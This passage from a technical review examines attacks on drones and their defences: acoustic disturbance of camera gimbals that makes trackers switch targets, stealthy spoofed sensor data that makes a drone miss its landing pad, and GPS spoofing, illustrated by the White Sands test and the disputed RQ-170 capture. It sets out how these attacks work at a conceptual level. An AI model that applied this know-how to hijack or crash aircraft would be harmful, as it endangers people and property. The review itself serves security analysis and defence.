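| DaSiamRPN | As SiamRPN, with extra protection against lookalikes | 0% / 0% | 92.6% / 97.2% | 98.1% / 100% |

Li and colleagues call switching without an attack negligible, which is accurate for three of the trackers but slightly understates the rate for SORT in calm air and KCF in strong wind. The attack still increased every tracker's switching rate several times over. The combined figure is less informative because wind alone made SORT lose its target in 75% of trials, nearly as often as it failed under attack.

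The trackers built to be robust switched targets more often than simpler, related trackers. According to Li and colleagues, when the view jumps, a weaker tracker loses everyone, while a robust one finds a clear human figure near where the target should be and locks on to it.

The results for the two motion-based trackers fit this account. SORT lost its target in about 38% of trials and UCMCTrack in about 25%, so correcting for camera movement seems to have turned some losses into switches. The account fits SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN less well. Both lost the target in only about 4% of trials, and DaSiamRPN switched more because it kept the right target less often, in 1% of trials compared with 9%. Chance may explain part of the difference, since the switching rates had standard deviations of 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points over three runs. The wider gap between the motion-based trackers and the two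 neural networks is too large to dismiss as chance.

A tracker's score on ordinary difficult video is therefore a poor guide to its safety under attack. For a drone maker, a tracker that stops tracking and alerts the operator may be better than one that always selects someone to follow.

The tracker switched between pedestrians much less often when the drone flew at 20 m, because the people became too small to track well and the tracker more often lost both. For cars, the switching rate was still 78.9% at 30 m. Because an attacker cannot see the drone's video, Li and colleagues used a substitute tracker to predict the drone's behaviour. In the main tests, they matched the substitute to the tracker under attack, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. The attack transferred poorly between trackers that rely on motion and trackers that rely on appearance.

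### Ten trials in the air

The paper's abstract reports a 95.5% success rate in real-world attacks on a commercial drone. This rate covers 110 trials and counts both target switches and target losses as successes. In 100 of those trials, the drone was on a stand and supplied the gimbal and camera, while a separate computer ran the same five research trackers as in the simulation.

With a vibrating device attached to the gimbal, the tracker switched targets in 39 of 50 stand trials and either switched or lost its target in 49. With a nearby speaker instead, the numbers were 42 and 48. Only the remaining ten trials tested the manufacturer's built-in tracking software. In those, the drone hovered about 5 m up with the device attached, and the tracking box switched to the wrong person in six trials and disappeared from both people in two more.

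The flights are important because Li and colleagues moved the drone's tracking box to the wrong person without any knowledge of its tracking software. But eight successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The drone was also hovering, so the trials showed that the box changed target but not that the drone would follow the wrong person. In the stand trials, the computer processed between 7.5 and 30 images a second, depending on the tracker. Slow processing probably made the attack easier, given Li and colleagues' finding about frame rates.

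The reviewers, whose comments the paper reprints, raise similar doubts. They note the small number of targets and the close range in the flight tests. They also say it is unclear whether sound moves other gimbals so easily in one direction, and how much of the effect comes from steady drift rather than rocking. Li and colleagues told the manufacturer about the weakness before publication and, at its request, left out the names of the drones, so owners can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

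### What the attacker would need

In the main version of the attack, the attacker first buys an identical gimbal and studies how it responds to sound. He then needs access to the victim's drone to attach the device, for instance by posing as a maintenance technician. During the flight, he needs sensors that continuously locate the drone, the true target and the false one, as well as live data on where the camera is pointing. The false target must be the same kind of object as the true one and stand on the correct side of it. That side depends on the gimbal model, because the view drifted mainly sideways on the industrial gimbal and mainly up or down on the consumer one.

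The speaker trials show that the sound can travel through air, which is a weaker finding than Li and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker does not need physical access to the drone. The speaker was about 10 cm below the gimbal of a stationary drone, and a camera underneath recorded which way the gimbal turned. In open air, sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance, so at 5 m the same speaker would deliver about a fiftieth of the pressure. Li and colleagues found that the gimbal's movement is proportional to the strength of the signal. If the speaker at 10 cm turned the camera as fast as in the example above, the shift at 5 m would drop from 4.5° per image to less than 0.1°.

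A stronger, more focused source could make up some of the difference. Li and colleagues cite earlier acoustic attacks on various devices that worked from up to 7.6 m away, and suggest that specialised equipment might reach beyond 100 m. Nobody has yet made a moving drone switch to a chosen target from such a range, using a live view of its gimbal. So far, Banshee has been shown to work only on a drone that someone has tampered with, though it could plausibly work on an untouched one.

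### Protecting the camera

The recovery methods for flight gyroscopes are hard to apply to gimbals. The methods of Wang et al. and Meng et al. both rely on a model of how motors and propellers move the whole aircraft. A gimbal has its own controller, and friction in its joints makes its movement harder to predict. Foam or other sound insulation around the gyroscope would weaken the attack but add weight and cost, and a strong enough sound might still get through.

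Adding a second gyroscope of a different type might help. Jeong and colleagues safely flew a drone with a speaker attached by using a gyroscope that did not respond to the sound disturbing the main one. Two identical gyroscopes would not help, because the same sound would disturb both. However, many gimbals have no room or wiring for a second gyroscope, and replacing the sensors in a finished product is difficult.

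For drones already in use, Li and colleagues favour comparing the gyroscope's readings with visual odometry. If the whole scene slides across the image in a way that the gyroscope's readings do not explain, either the gyroscope or the visual odometry is wrong. The check needs only the existing camera and a software update, but they report no test of it, and an attacker might try to deceive the camera as well. After an alarm, the software could limit how fast the gimbal turns. They found that this makes the attack less successful, but it also makes the drone worse at tracking targets that move quickly.

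### Takeover and escape

Li and colleagues name two uses for switching a drone's target, both of which rely on the same technique. In a takeover, a drone that is following someone else, such as its owner, starts to follow the attacker. In an escape, a drone that is watching the attacker starts to follow someone else.

An attacker who takes over a drone this way could steal it by leading it away and catching it. The tested version is of little use for theft, because anyone who can attach a device to the gimbal could already take the drone. A working remote version would make theft more practical, particularly of filming drones that fly without anyone watching the screen. An owner who is watching can select the right person again or fly the drone home manually.

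Escape matters more to the police, because nothing alerts the pilot when the tracker switches to another person. In Li and colleagues' simulations, even the tracker's confidence stayed about the same. Trackers that rely on appearance switched much more often when the two people looked identical, which is also when a pilot is least likely to notice. After a switch, officers could stop a passer-by while the suspect walks away, and the recording would appear to show one unbroken pursuit.

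A pilot could watch for a sudden swing of the camera, which turned by up to 30.2° on average in successful simulated attacks. A police force could require the pilot to confirm the person's identity after any such swing, and again before officers act on what the drone shows. The attack's effect in a crowd is less certain, because Li and colleagues tested only two people at a time and do not claim that an attacker could choose between several. Someone who only wants to escape may not care which bystander the drone follows.

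A military operator following a vehicle could lose it in the same way and report another vehicle's position. Li and colleagues did not test military drones, and reconnaissance aircraft generally watch from much further away than the few metres at which acoustic attacks have worked. A drone with its camera fixed to the body has no gimbal for this attack to turn. The most serious case would be a weapon that combines a gimbal camera with terminal guidance, because a switch of target late in the flight could direct it at a civilian car. Confirming the target only before launch would not catch that error. The operator would have to keep watching the image, with a working link and enough time to call off the strike.

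## False inputs during automatic landing

An operator who notices that a drone at cruising height is following the wrong car can usually correct it, but near the ground there may be no time. A drone that loses power at 4 m hits the ground 0.9 seconds later, before a person could recognise the fault and react. People, walls and wires are also much closer, so a sideways error of one metre, which hardly matters at 60 m, can cause an injury at 2 m.

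Landing also ends with the software stopping the motors, which it may be unable to undo. If they stop in the air, a multi-rotor probably tumbles, and restarting them helps only if enough height remains to regain control. False data can therefore make a drone land beside its pad or stop its motors far above it. Researchers have deliberately made a drone miss its landing marker, but only in simulation, while accidental early motor cut-offs have brought down real aircraft.

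### A landing attack with consistent data

In *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) studied a four-rotor drone that follows a moving ground vehicle and lands on it. The vehicle carries an ArUco marker, a square black-and-white pattern. Because the marker's real size is known, the software can calculate its direction and distance from a single image taken by the downward-facing camera. The drone climbs until the marker comes into view, moves towards it and switches to a landing mode once it is close enough.

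An attacker who altered only the camera image could make the marker appear a metre to one side, and the drone would fly there. But the satellite receiver and inertial sensors would still measure the drone's true movements, and an anomaly detector could pick up the mismatch with the image. The three researchers therefore had their attacker falsify the images and the sensor data together.

The attacker in effect invents a phantom drone that obeys the same physics as the real one and receives the same motor commands, but starts with a slightly different tilt. The attacker changes the sensor data, and the marker's place and size in the image, to match the phantom. The control software then steers the phantom correctly to the marker, while the real drone drifts away from it.

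In the experiments, the phantom's tilt differed from the real drone's by 0.01, presumably in radians, which is about half a degree. By a rough calculation, a drone with that much extra tilt accelerates sideways at about a hundredth of gravity, or 0.1 m/s². Without wind or air resistance, it would be 1 m off after 4.5 seconds and 3 m off after nearly 8. The false data never have to jump suddenly, because the gap widens as it would between two real drones with slightly different tilts.

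### What "stealthy" means

Every anomaly detector sometimes raises a false alarm. Let p_FA be the probability of an alarm in normal flight and p_TD the probability of an alarm during an attack. Khazraei and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if

p_TD ≤ p_FA

for every possible detector at every moment. Against such an attack, the best detector does no better than one that raises alarms at random. Because strict stealth may be unattainable, they also define a weaker version, in which no detector's p_TD exceeds its p_FA by more than a small amount ε. If ε is 0.02, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can raise an alarm at most 3% of the time during the attack.

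The detector can therefore still raise alarms during the attack, but only about as often as usual, which gives the operator no reason to take them more seriously than before. If the detector checks ten times a second and 1% of checks raise a false alarm, there would be a false alarm every ten seconds on average, and no operator could act on every one.

The team tested the attack in a simulator that ran the PX4 flight software, with two detectors set to a false-alarm rate of 1%. One, a statistical detector, raises an alarm if the readings differ too much from the Kalman filter's prediction. The other, a neural network, looks for abnormal sequences of data. The table gives the alarm rates during the attack, with the statistical detector first in each pair.

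| Size of the initial error | Following the vehicle | Landing on it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9% / 1.1% | 1.0% / 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.9% / 1.4% | 1.1% / 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 26% / 55% | 55% / 79% |

A large initial error reveals the attack because the data jump when it begins. A very small one is nearly undetectable but takes longer to push the drone off course, and the drone may land before the error has grown enough to matter.

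In the vehicle-following task, the drone was 3 m off its path when the vehicle left the camera's view and the researchers stopped the attack. In the landing task, it was about 1 m from the marker when the vehicle left the view. This distance may be smaller because a downward-facing camera covers less ground at lower heights. Khazraei and colleagues describe the outcome as landing in the wrong place, but the 1 m figure comes from a plotted flight path, not a series of measured touchdown points.

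An error of 1 m is about ten times what PX4 gives for landing with an infrared beacon, but smaller than an ordinary satellite positioning error. It would make little difference on a wide, empty field, but a drone landing on the roof of a moving van would probably miss.

### How much access the attack requires

The attacker has to read the drone's sensor data and camera images during the flight and replace both before they reach the controller. He also needs the drone's motor commands and a good model of its motion. The paper assumes that a weakness in the drone's communication network gives him this access. In a small drone, the sensors are usually wired directly to the autopilot, so in practice he might need malicious software on board or a component that someone has tampered with.

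Anyone with that much control could probably crash or steal the drone by simpler means. The phantom adds concealment, because the flight log would record a normal approach and investigators might blame the wind or the pilot. That could appeal to a state or a saboteur who wants a loss to look accidental, but it is of little use to someone who only wants to bring the drone down.

The simulation also favoured the attacker. A simulated drone behaves much as its equations predict, whereas a real one carries varying loads, has worn propellers and flies through gusts. Each difference between the attacker's model and the aircraft would leave small inconsistencies in the data. Testing two detectors over ten runs also can't establish that the attack is stealthy, because the definition of stealth requires that no detector would work.

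The results are better for the defender when the attacker can alter only the images. Khazraei and colleagues report separate detection rates for following and landing, but their text and table captions disagree about which is which. In one set, the statistical detector raised an alarm 79% of the time when the drone was 0.4 m off, and every time from 0.6 m. In the other, it did so 65% of the time at 0.4 m and 81% at 0.5 m. In both sets, the detector, which compared the images with the other sensors, caught most errors of half a metre. A defender therefore gains a lot by protecting even one important sensor from the attacker.

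### Copied markers and misleading ground

That check works because the altered picture conflicts with the drone's real movement. If someone copies a landing marker and lays the copy on a road, there is no such conflict, because the camera sees a real object that moves through the image as anything on the ground should. The only sign of the attack is that the marker isn't where the map puts the pad. Satellite positioning errors of several metres make that comparison less precise for a fixed pad, and a pad on a moving vehicle isn't on the map.

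Landing markers are easy to copy because they are designed to be easy to read. According to *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* (2025), earlier systems detected an "H", a "T" or a circle. ArUco markers became popular because they give a more accurate position, make the pad's orientation less ambiguous, and encode an identification number. The number distinguishes one pad from another but doesn't prove that a pad is genuine, since anyone who can photograph the marker can reproduce it.

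Much of the engineering effort goes into detecting markers despite fog, sun glare, shadows and low resolution. *Towards Robust Autonomous Landing Systems* presents neural networks as the more robust alternative in poor light or when something partly covers the pad. Work also continues on the patterns themselves, and *Recursive ArUco Markers* (2026), for example, proposes a scalable design for drone landing pads. A neural network copes better with fog than a fixed decoding rule, but it may introduce a new weakness, because adversarial patches exploit this sort of model. FlyTrap transfers poorly between trackers, which suggests that an attacker would need to know the network fairly well.

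*Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for emergency landings away from any pad. A neural network gives every pixel of the camera image a risk value, and the software picks a low-risk landing zone from the resulting map. The software applies different safety thresholds at different heights and steadies the chosen point over time, so that the drone doesn't swerve between candidates as cars and people move.

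In principle, a pattern on the ground could lower the risk value of a dangerous spot, or raise the values of all the safe ones until the drone found nowhere to land. Steadying the landing point would filter out a brief misreading, but not the effect of a pattern that stays in view throughout the descent. This is inferred from how such systems work, not shown by experiment. Settling the question would require a closed-loop test, because the network receives images of the same patch of ground from a constantly changing distance as the drone descends.

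### Two Amazon drones that cut their motors in the air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. According to a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), the first drone dropped its parcel at a dummy house, returned to its pad and began to land. At 217 feet (66 m) it cut power to all six propellers and fell. The second did the same at 183 feet (56 m).

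False lidar readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) documents that Bloomberg reviewed. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* copies the NTSB's record, which lists the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update" that led to the loss of power.

The role of the weather is less clear. Bloomberg described light rain and reported that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that, according to the final report, there was no rain in the area that day. The disagreement affects how much the crashes reveal about deliberate attacks. If raindrops upset the lidar, something outside the drone could produce a false height, and perhaps a person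 could too. If the update was enough by itself, the crashes show only what happens once the software accepts a false height.

The previous model, the MK27, also detected the ground with two metal prongs under its body, called squat switches, which were pushed in when the drone touched down. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing if two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) agreed. The MK30 has no squat switches. Under the older rule, the software would have rejected a false lidar reading at 66 m because neither switch would have been pressed.

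Amazon called the report misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She said the company had found ways to replicate the removed sensors and the new drone was safer than its predecessors. Amazon's objection has some merit, because the MK27 was a different aircraft with its own weaknesses and the description of its voting rule comes from an anonymous source. But Amazon's published reply does not explain why that rule would have failed here. Even a barometer or satellite height with an error of several metres could have ruled out a touchdown at 66 m.

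Amazon paused its delivery flights early in 2025 and said the crashes were not the main reason. In a post about its testing, it said that dust could interfere with an altitude sensor and, in extremely rare cases, produce a false height above the ground, but that it had never had "an actual safety issue" with this. The post is about dust on delivery routes and does not mention the test crashes two months earlier, in which a false height brought down two drones. The Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the altitude-sensing system in March, and flights resumed in April. Kudrna said the drone now used several sensor inputs, so a faulty lidar reading could no longer cause an accident, but declined to describe how.

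### How many sensors must agree

Squat switches don't protect an aircraft if the software combines them badly with other signals. In June 2019, a prototype passenger aircraft from Aurora Flight Sciences crashed in Virginia with nobody on board. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the crash, the autopilot went into ground mode if either the squat switches or a sudden change in acceleration indicated touchdown. During an automatic landing, strong airframe vibration briefly exceeded the acceleration threshold, so the eight lift motors went to idle and the aircraft dropped onto the runway. The aircraft also carried a radar altimeter, which measures height with radio waves, but the landing software didn't use it to detect the ground in that test.

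The risk of a false cut-off depends heavily on how many sensors must agree before the motors stop. Suppose each of three sensors wrongly indicates touchdown once in 1,000 landings, and their errors are independent. If any one sensor can stop the motors, a false cut-off occurs about three times in 1,000 landings. If two must agree, it occurs about three times in a million. Requiring all three would reduce that to once in a billion, but a single sensor that missed a real touchdown would then leave the propellers spinning on the ground, so two out of three is a sensible compromise.

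The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, and this assumption is weakest when someone is trying to cause the error. Three lidars of the same make could all fail in the same dust, and sound that disturbs one gyroscope also disturbs an identical one. The two MK30s that crashed had the same kind of lidar and the same new software, and they failed four minutes apart. The MK27's rule had a similar weakness, because mud or ice might jam both switches, which would then outvote a correct lidar. Different kinds of sensors are harder to deceive together, because an attacker who managed to give a lidar a false distance would need another method to press a switch or change the air pressure.

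Designers also have to decide what happens when a sensor is absent. PX4's touchdown detector treats a condition it cannot check as met, so removing a sensor can disable a safeguard without warning. It would be safer for the software to keep the motors running and prompt the operator unless an independent measurement shows that the drone is near the ground.

### Breaking off the descent

If the sensors disagree before touchdown, the drone can stop descending and climb away. This has little downside at 30 m, but it becomes riskier as the battery drains. An attacker who can make a marker flicker in and out of view could also exploit this by causing repeated aborted landings until the low battery forces the drone down. Limiting the number of attempts and having an alternative landing site would make this attack less effective.

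Climbing away from a landing also requires clear air. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on a later MK30 accident in February 2025 describes a test of the drone's emergency landing procedure. Amazon's staff had put a cart in the delivery area, and an employee flew another drone above the MK30 as it hovered. The test ended in a collision that substantially damaged the aircraft. Having obstacles above and below at once is unusual, but it forces the software to choose between bad options.

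The procedure has also worked in service. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a customer's garden in Waco, Texas. According to FLYING, it then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which the drone switches to vertical flight and scans the ground for a clear spot. Nobody was hurt.

### Pads that are harder to imitate

An authenticated pad would counter a copied marker by sending the drone a message that only a holder of a secret key could produce. The message would change at every landing, so a recording would be useless. The drone would descend only if both the marker and the message were correct.

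Such a message shows that the genuine pad is nearby, but not that the marker under the camera belongs to it. Someone could lay a false marker a few metres from the real one while the real pad kept transmitting. Sending the message from the marker itself would be safer, for instance as a pattern of flashes from lights around its edge, because the camera could then see where the message came from. The drone would also need a rule for what to do if it received no response from the pad. If it then relied on the printed marker alone, it would lose the protection the message was meant to provide.

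Operators can also change the pad's appearance to suit the software. In 2021, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, in *Unadversarial Examples*, turned the usual method for computing an adversarial patch around. An attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that maximises the model's error L on the correct label y:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y).

They minimised the same quantity to produce a pattern that makes the object as easy as possible for the model to recognise. One of their main examples was a landing pad seen at an odd angle or through snow, smoke or rain. The operator can redesign the pad's surface without changing the drone's software, which makes the method suitable for commercial drones.

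On a standard collection of photographs, a patch covering 5% of the image raised the model's accuracy by 26.3%. With artificial fog, blur and other disturbances, the average gain was 31.7 percentage points. In tests with a simulated drone, the patch made landings much more reliable, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021). The model can still recognise the object if the patch comes off or something covers it, whereas a system that depends on a code fails if the code is lost or covered.

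These patches protect against bad weather but not against attackers. Salman and colleagues also put patches for one class on images of another. The model predicted the image's class 60.3% of the time and the patch's class 31.2% of the time. They saw this as a good result because the model hadn't learned to ignore the object. It is less reassuring for a defender, because a patch designed to be recognised as a landing pad might sometimes make the software detect a pad in a car park. The more easily the network recognises the pattern, the more useful a copy may be to an attacker. An unadversarial surface therefore needs authentication at least as much as a plain marker does.

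### Parcels, medical cargo and moving decks

Parcel drones can avoid much of the danger by not landing at the customer's home. Amazon's MK30 releases its parcel from about 13 feet (4 m) and lands at an Amazon site, where staff can guard the pad and check it for stray markers. Its predecessor could land in a garden, where the customer or a neighbour might have left objects. The drone is still exposed during an emergency landing, when it has to choose unfamiliar ground near houses.

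A failure there could be serious because the MK30 weighs about 78 pounds (35 kg), according to the FAA. Without air resistance, a fall from 66 m would take 3.7 seconds and end at about 130 km/h. The December crashes happened on a closed range, but the same model now flies over towns. FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* reports that one hit an apartment building in a suburb of Dallas. A delivery company therefore has good reason to fix its touchdown checks even if it never expects an attacker.

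Medical drones differ from parcel drones mainly in the harm a delay can do. A parcel can go back to the depot, but a blood sample or an urgently needed drug may lose its value if the drone keeps aborting its approach, so an attacker could do harm without causing a crash. But medical flights often connect a small number of known sites, so a hospital can provide an authenticated pad, a person to watch the landing and a second pad nearby. If the satellite fix is also false, the drone may never get close enough to either pad for its camera to help.

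Landing on a ship or vehicle is the hardest case because the pad moves, sometimes up and down as well as sideways, and a drone that misses it by a metre may end up in the sea or under the wheels. The drone can't check the pad's position against a map, but the ship or vehicle can measure its own motion and send it to the drone over an authenticated link. The drone could then compare that motion with the marker's movement in the image. Against the attack that Khazraei and colleagues simulated, this would give the drone data from an outside source, which an attacker who controlled only the drone's own sensors could not make agree with the phantom. A military crew under radio silence would have to give up that check or replace the link with a short-range optical signal from the deck.

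## Capturing a drone with false satellite signals

False satellite signals can send a drone to the wrong place long before its landing pad comes into view. In June 2012, researchers from the University of Texas used counterfeit GPS signals to capture a small unmanned helicopter at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and they published an account of the flight. The test involved a known aircraft at a measured distance. Six months earlier, Iran had shown an American RQ-170 stealth drone on television, and an Iranian engineer claimed that his side had brought it down by the same method. The detailed version of that claim rests on an interview with the engineer, whose name nobody has published.

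### How a receiver follows a counterfeit

A satellite-navigation receiver measures its distance from each satellite by timing the signal. Each satellite transmits a known, repeating code, along with a message that gives its position and the time. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it until it lines up with the received code. The size of the shift shows how long the signal took to arrive. Radio waves travel about 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so a tiny timing error shifts the calculated position by metres. With distances to at least four satellites, the receiver can work out its position and correct its own clock.

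The civil codes are public, so a forger can produce signals in the right format. The genuine signals travel more than 20,000 km and arrive weaker than the receiver's thermal noise, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation*, a survey of attacks and defences by Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026). The receiver can find them only because it has a copy of the code to compare with what arrives, and a tracking loop then keeps shifting that copy to stay on the best match.

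In the smoothest form of spoofing, the attacker synchronizes false signals with the genuine ones, so the receiver's computed position doesn't jump. Once the false signals are stronger, the receiver's tracking loops follow them. The attacker then gradually changes their timing, which moves the computed position away from the true one. A cruder attack forces the receiver to lose the genuine signals and lock on to false ones, which causes an interruption that software can detect.

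### The test at White Sands

The US Department of Homeland Security invited the Texas team to the range, where the test took place on 19 June 2012. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) identifies the target as a Hornet Mini, about 1.5 m long and weighing about 4.5 kg, which the three researchers considered representative of police drones. It belonged to the university and was unmodified. It hovered about 18 m above a sandy basin, and the counterfeit signals came from a hilltop about 620 m away. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys’ Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* instead puts the distance at about a kilometre, and the laboratory's later article in Scientific American, *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, puts it at about half a kilometre.

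The false signals captured the receiver immediately. The team then made the receiver report a movement that wasn't happening, and the drone moved the opposite way to compensate. In the last three demonstrations the reported movement was a climb, so the drone descended sharply. According to Inside GNSS, a safety pilot took manual control just before the drone would have hit the ground.

The descent is odd at first sight, because the Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter and ignored the height from the satellite receiver. But its Kalman filter did use the receiver's vertical speed to predict the next height, and then corrected the prediction with the altimeter. Suppose the counterfeit signals add a false climb of w metres per second, and each second the filter removes a fraction k of the gap between its estimate and the altimeter reading. The gap stops growing when the two effects balance:

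k × gap = w, so gap = w / k.

In an invented example with a false climb of 2 m/s and a k of 0.1, the estimate would end up 20 m above the drone's real height. A drone ordered to hover at 18 m would hit the ground while its software still estimated that it was too high. A real filter is more complicated, but the example shows that an independent sensor, even a perfectly working altimeter, protects the drone only if the filter gives it enough weight.

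The safety pilot could save the aircraft because he could see it and because flying by hand did not rely on the false position fix. At 2 m/s, a descent from 18 m lasts nine seconds, which is enough time for someone already watching with a controller in hand to take over. An operator working beyond visual line of sight would have only the drone's own data, which would show it holding its height or climbing.

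### How finely a captured drone can be steered

In tests at White Sands and at the university, the team showed short-term control in three dimensions, well short of being able to fly the drone wherever they liked. Capturing the receiver breaks the feedback that normally keeps the drone in place, so the attacker has to supply it. According to Shepard and his colleagues, the attacker must know the drone's true position to within metres in real time, and must have a model of how its autopilot reacts and an estimate of its intended path. They write that making a drone crash "is not difficult with a spoofer, but fine-grained control certainly is".

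The third requirement matters less for a hovering drone, which is meant to stay in place. A drone flying a route is harder to capture because the attacker has to separate the movement he caused from the drone's planned movement. The university's announcement mentioned a plan to capture a moving drone from 10 km away. *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard and colleagues, 2014), the journal paper that followed, analysed the control of a moving drone with a simplified model of how it flies. The flight evidence is therefore for a hovering drone at close range, and the case for steering a moving one depends more on theory.

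In later work, precise control still looks difficult. In 2022, *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* reported tests on popular DJI and Autel drones in a closed chamber, where an operator changed the false position in real time. The paper treats complete control without a crash as a separate and harder problem than deceiving the receiver. Zeng and colleagues also describe a simulation platform on which false positions made two drones collide at a chosen point. The platform was built to detect where the drones were, which an attacker outdoors would struggle to do.

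A vandal who doesn't care where the drone comes down can use much simpler equipment than a thief who wants it intact. Shepard and colleagues estimated in 2012 that more than 100 university researchers could build a spoofer as sophisticated as theirs with a year of dedicated work, and that simpler commercial equipment could already confuse a drone. The number of people able to confuse a drone has probably grown a good deal since then, because Zeng and colleagues report that cheap programmable radios can now severely disrupt the receivers that commercial drones commonly use.

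### What Iran claimed and what the United States said

The RQ-170 was an unarmed reconnaissance drone used by the CIA. According to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011), American operators lost contact with it on 29 November 2011. Iranian television showed it on 8 December with a dent in its left wing and banners covering its underside.

A week later, *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, in The Christian Science Monitor, gave the fullest version of Iran's account. The engineer, who said he was working on the captured aircraft, claimed that Iranian specialists had jammed its communication links, which made it switch to autopilot and head home. According to him, they then fed it a false GPS position, so that it landed near Kashmar, about 225 km inside Iran, as if at its base in Afghanistan. He said the two places were at nearly the same altitude, and that an altitude error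 of a few metres explained the damage to the drone's underside.

American officials said the drone had malfunctioned. ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011) reported that the military had acknowledged only that operators lost control of an unmanned aircraft over western Afghanistan, and that Pentagon spokesmen declined to identify the type. The firm denials came from anonymous sources. One told the Associated Press that "the Iranians had nothing to do with it", and another told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous". At least one anonymous source disagreed, telling the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, that US reports pointed to GPS spoofing.

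### The argument over encrypted signals

American military aircraft can use encrypted GPS signals, whose codes are secret. The main technical objection to Iran's account is that a forger can't generate a convincing copy of these signals without the code. Ted Beneigh, a drone specialist at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, told the Associated Press it was "highly unlikely" that Iran had equipment able to interfere with the RQ-170's navigation.

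Some experts suggested a possible way round the objection, in which Iran jammed the encrypted signals and forged the civil ones. This would work if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civil GPS, but the aircraft is classified and nobody outside the programme knows whether they did. Shepard and colleagues mention the possibility but call the Iranian claims "highly questionable". Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*, found a similar view among GPS specialists, who thought the technique possible but were not confident of it.

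In The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*, Dennis Gormley of the University of Pittsburgh doubted that Iranian air defences could have found a stealth drone. An aviation website countered that a Russian system recently delivered to Iran could have detected the drone's radio traffic instead of its radar reflection. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought Iran could have hijacked the drone only with Russian or Chinese help, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in how the drone's makers had applied the encryption.

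If the drone really was flying home by itself, Iran would not have needed the fine-grained control that the Texas team found difficult at White Sands. A constant false offset in the drone's position would have been enough, because the drone would have flown to a point displaced from its base by the same distance in the opposite direction and landed there as normal. This makes the engineer's account more coherent than its critics allowed.

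The size of the offset is a bigger problem. He also said that the landing site and the base shared either a latitude or a longitude, so that his team had to change only one coordinate. If the base was Kandahar, where observers first spotted the type, neither matches, because Kashmar is nearly four degrees further north and more than seven degrees further west, roughly 800 km away. A good military inertial system drifts by perhaps a kilometre or two an hour, so its estimate would conflict with a false position hundreds of kilometres out unless the software eventually accepted the satellite fix, as PX4 does by default. American engineers said at the time that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation. But the drone may have flown from another base, which would change the distance.

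Some of the evidence each side cites fits both accounts. The defence analyst Loren Thompson argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran* that the drone's automatic return to base had not worked, which suggested a software or mechanical failure. In Iran's account, however, the automatic return did work but ended in the wrong place. The drone's condition does not settle the question either. Iran said an uncontrolled landing would have done more damage, while several American experts thought the hidden underside pointed to such a landing.

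A malfunction is the likelier explanation because it requires neither a secret capability nor an exploitable design flaw, but the evidence for it is still thin. Government Executive noted that officials had no sign of hacking, but that it was unclear how they would know. Neither government has released a flight record that would settle the matter. It has not been established whether the drone accepted civil signals, whether Iran transmitted false ones, or what caused the loss of contact, so retellings such as NDTV's *The Beast Of Kandahar* still give both versions.

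### Encrypted and authenticated signals

Encryption protects military receivers against forged signals but not against jamming, so a drone still needs another way to navigate when it loses the signal. Encryption also doesn't fully prevent replay attacks, in which an attacker rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay. Zeng and colleagues note that these attacks can target even encrypted military signals, and name the US military's newer M-code as one of the cryptographic measures against them.

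Civil users can't have a secret code, because millions of receivers would have to share it, but authentication lets a receiver check who produced a signal while leaving it open to everyone. Galileo's version, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, adds a cryptographic tag to the satellite's message and discloses the key only afterwards. The receiver stores the message and checks the tag once the key arrives, whereas a forger would need the key before its release. The European Union declared the service operational in July 2025, so by 2026 drone makers could use it free of charge with a compatible receiver.

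This protects the contents of the message but doesn't directly prove when the signal left the satellite. The receiver computes distance from that timing, so replay remains a concern. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues described a stronger option, which places the unpredictable signature in the ranging code itself. The proposals for civil GPS at that time would have left five minutes between checks of each satellite's signal, enough time for a drone to fly a long way.

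How the drone handles a failed check matters as much as the cryptography. If its software automatically switches to unauthenticated signals whenever the authenticated ones are lost, it has the same weakness that some experts suspected in the RQ-170. A safer design would treat the loss as a warning and navigate by other sensors while they remain accurate enough.

### Antennas that check direction

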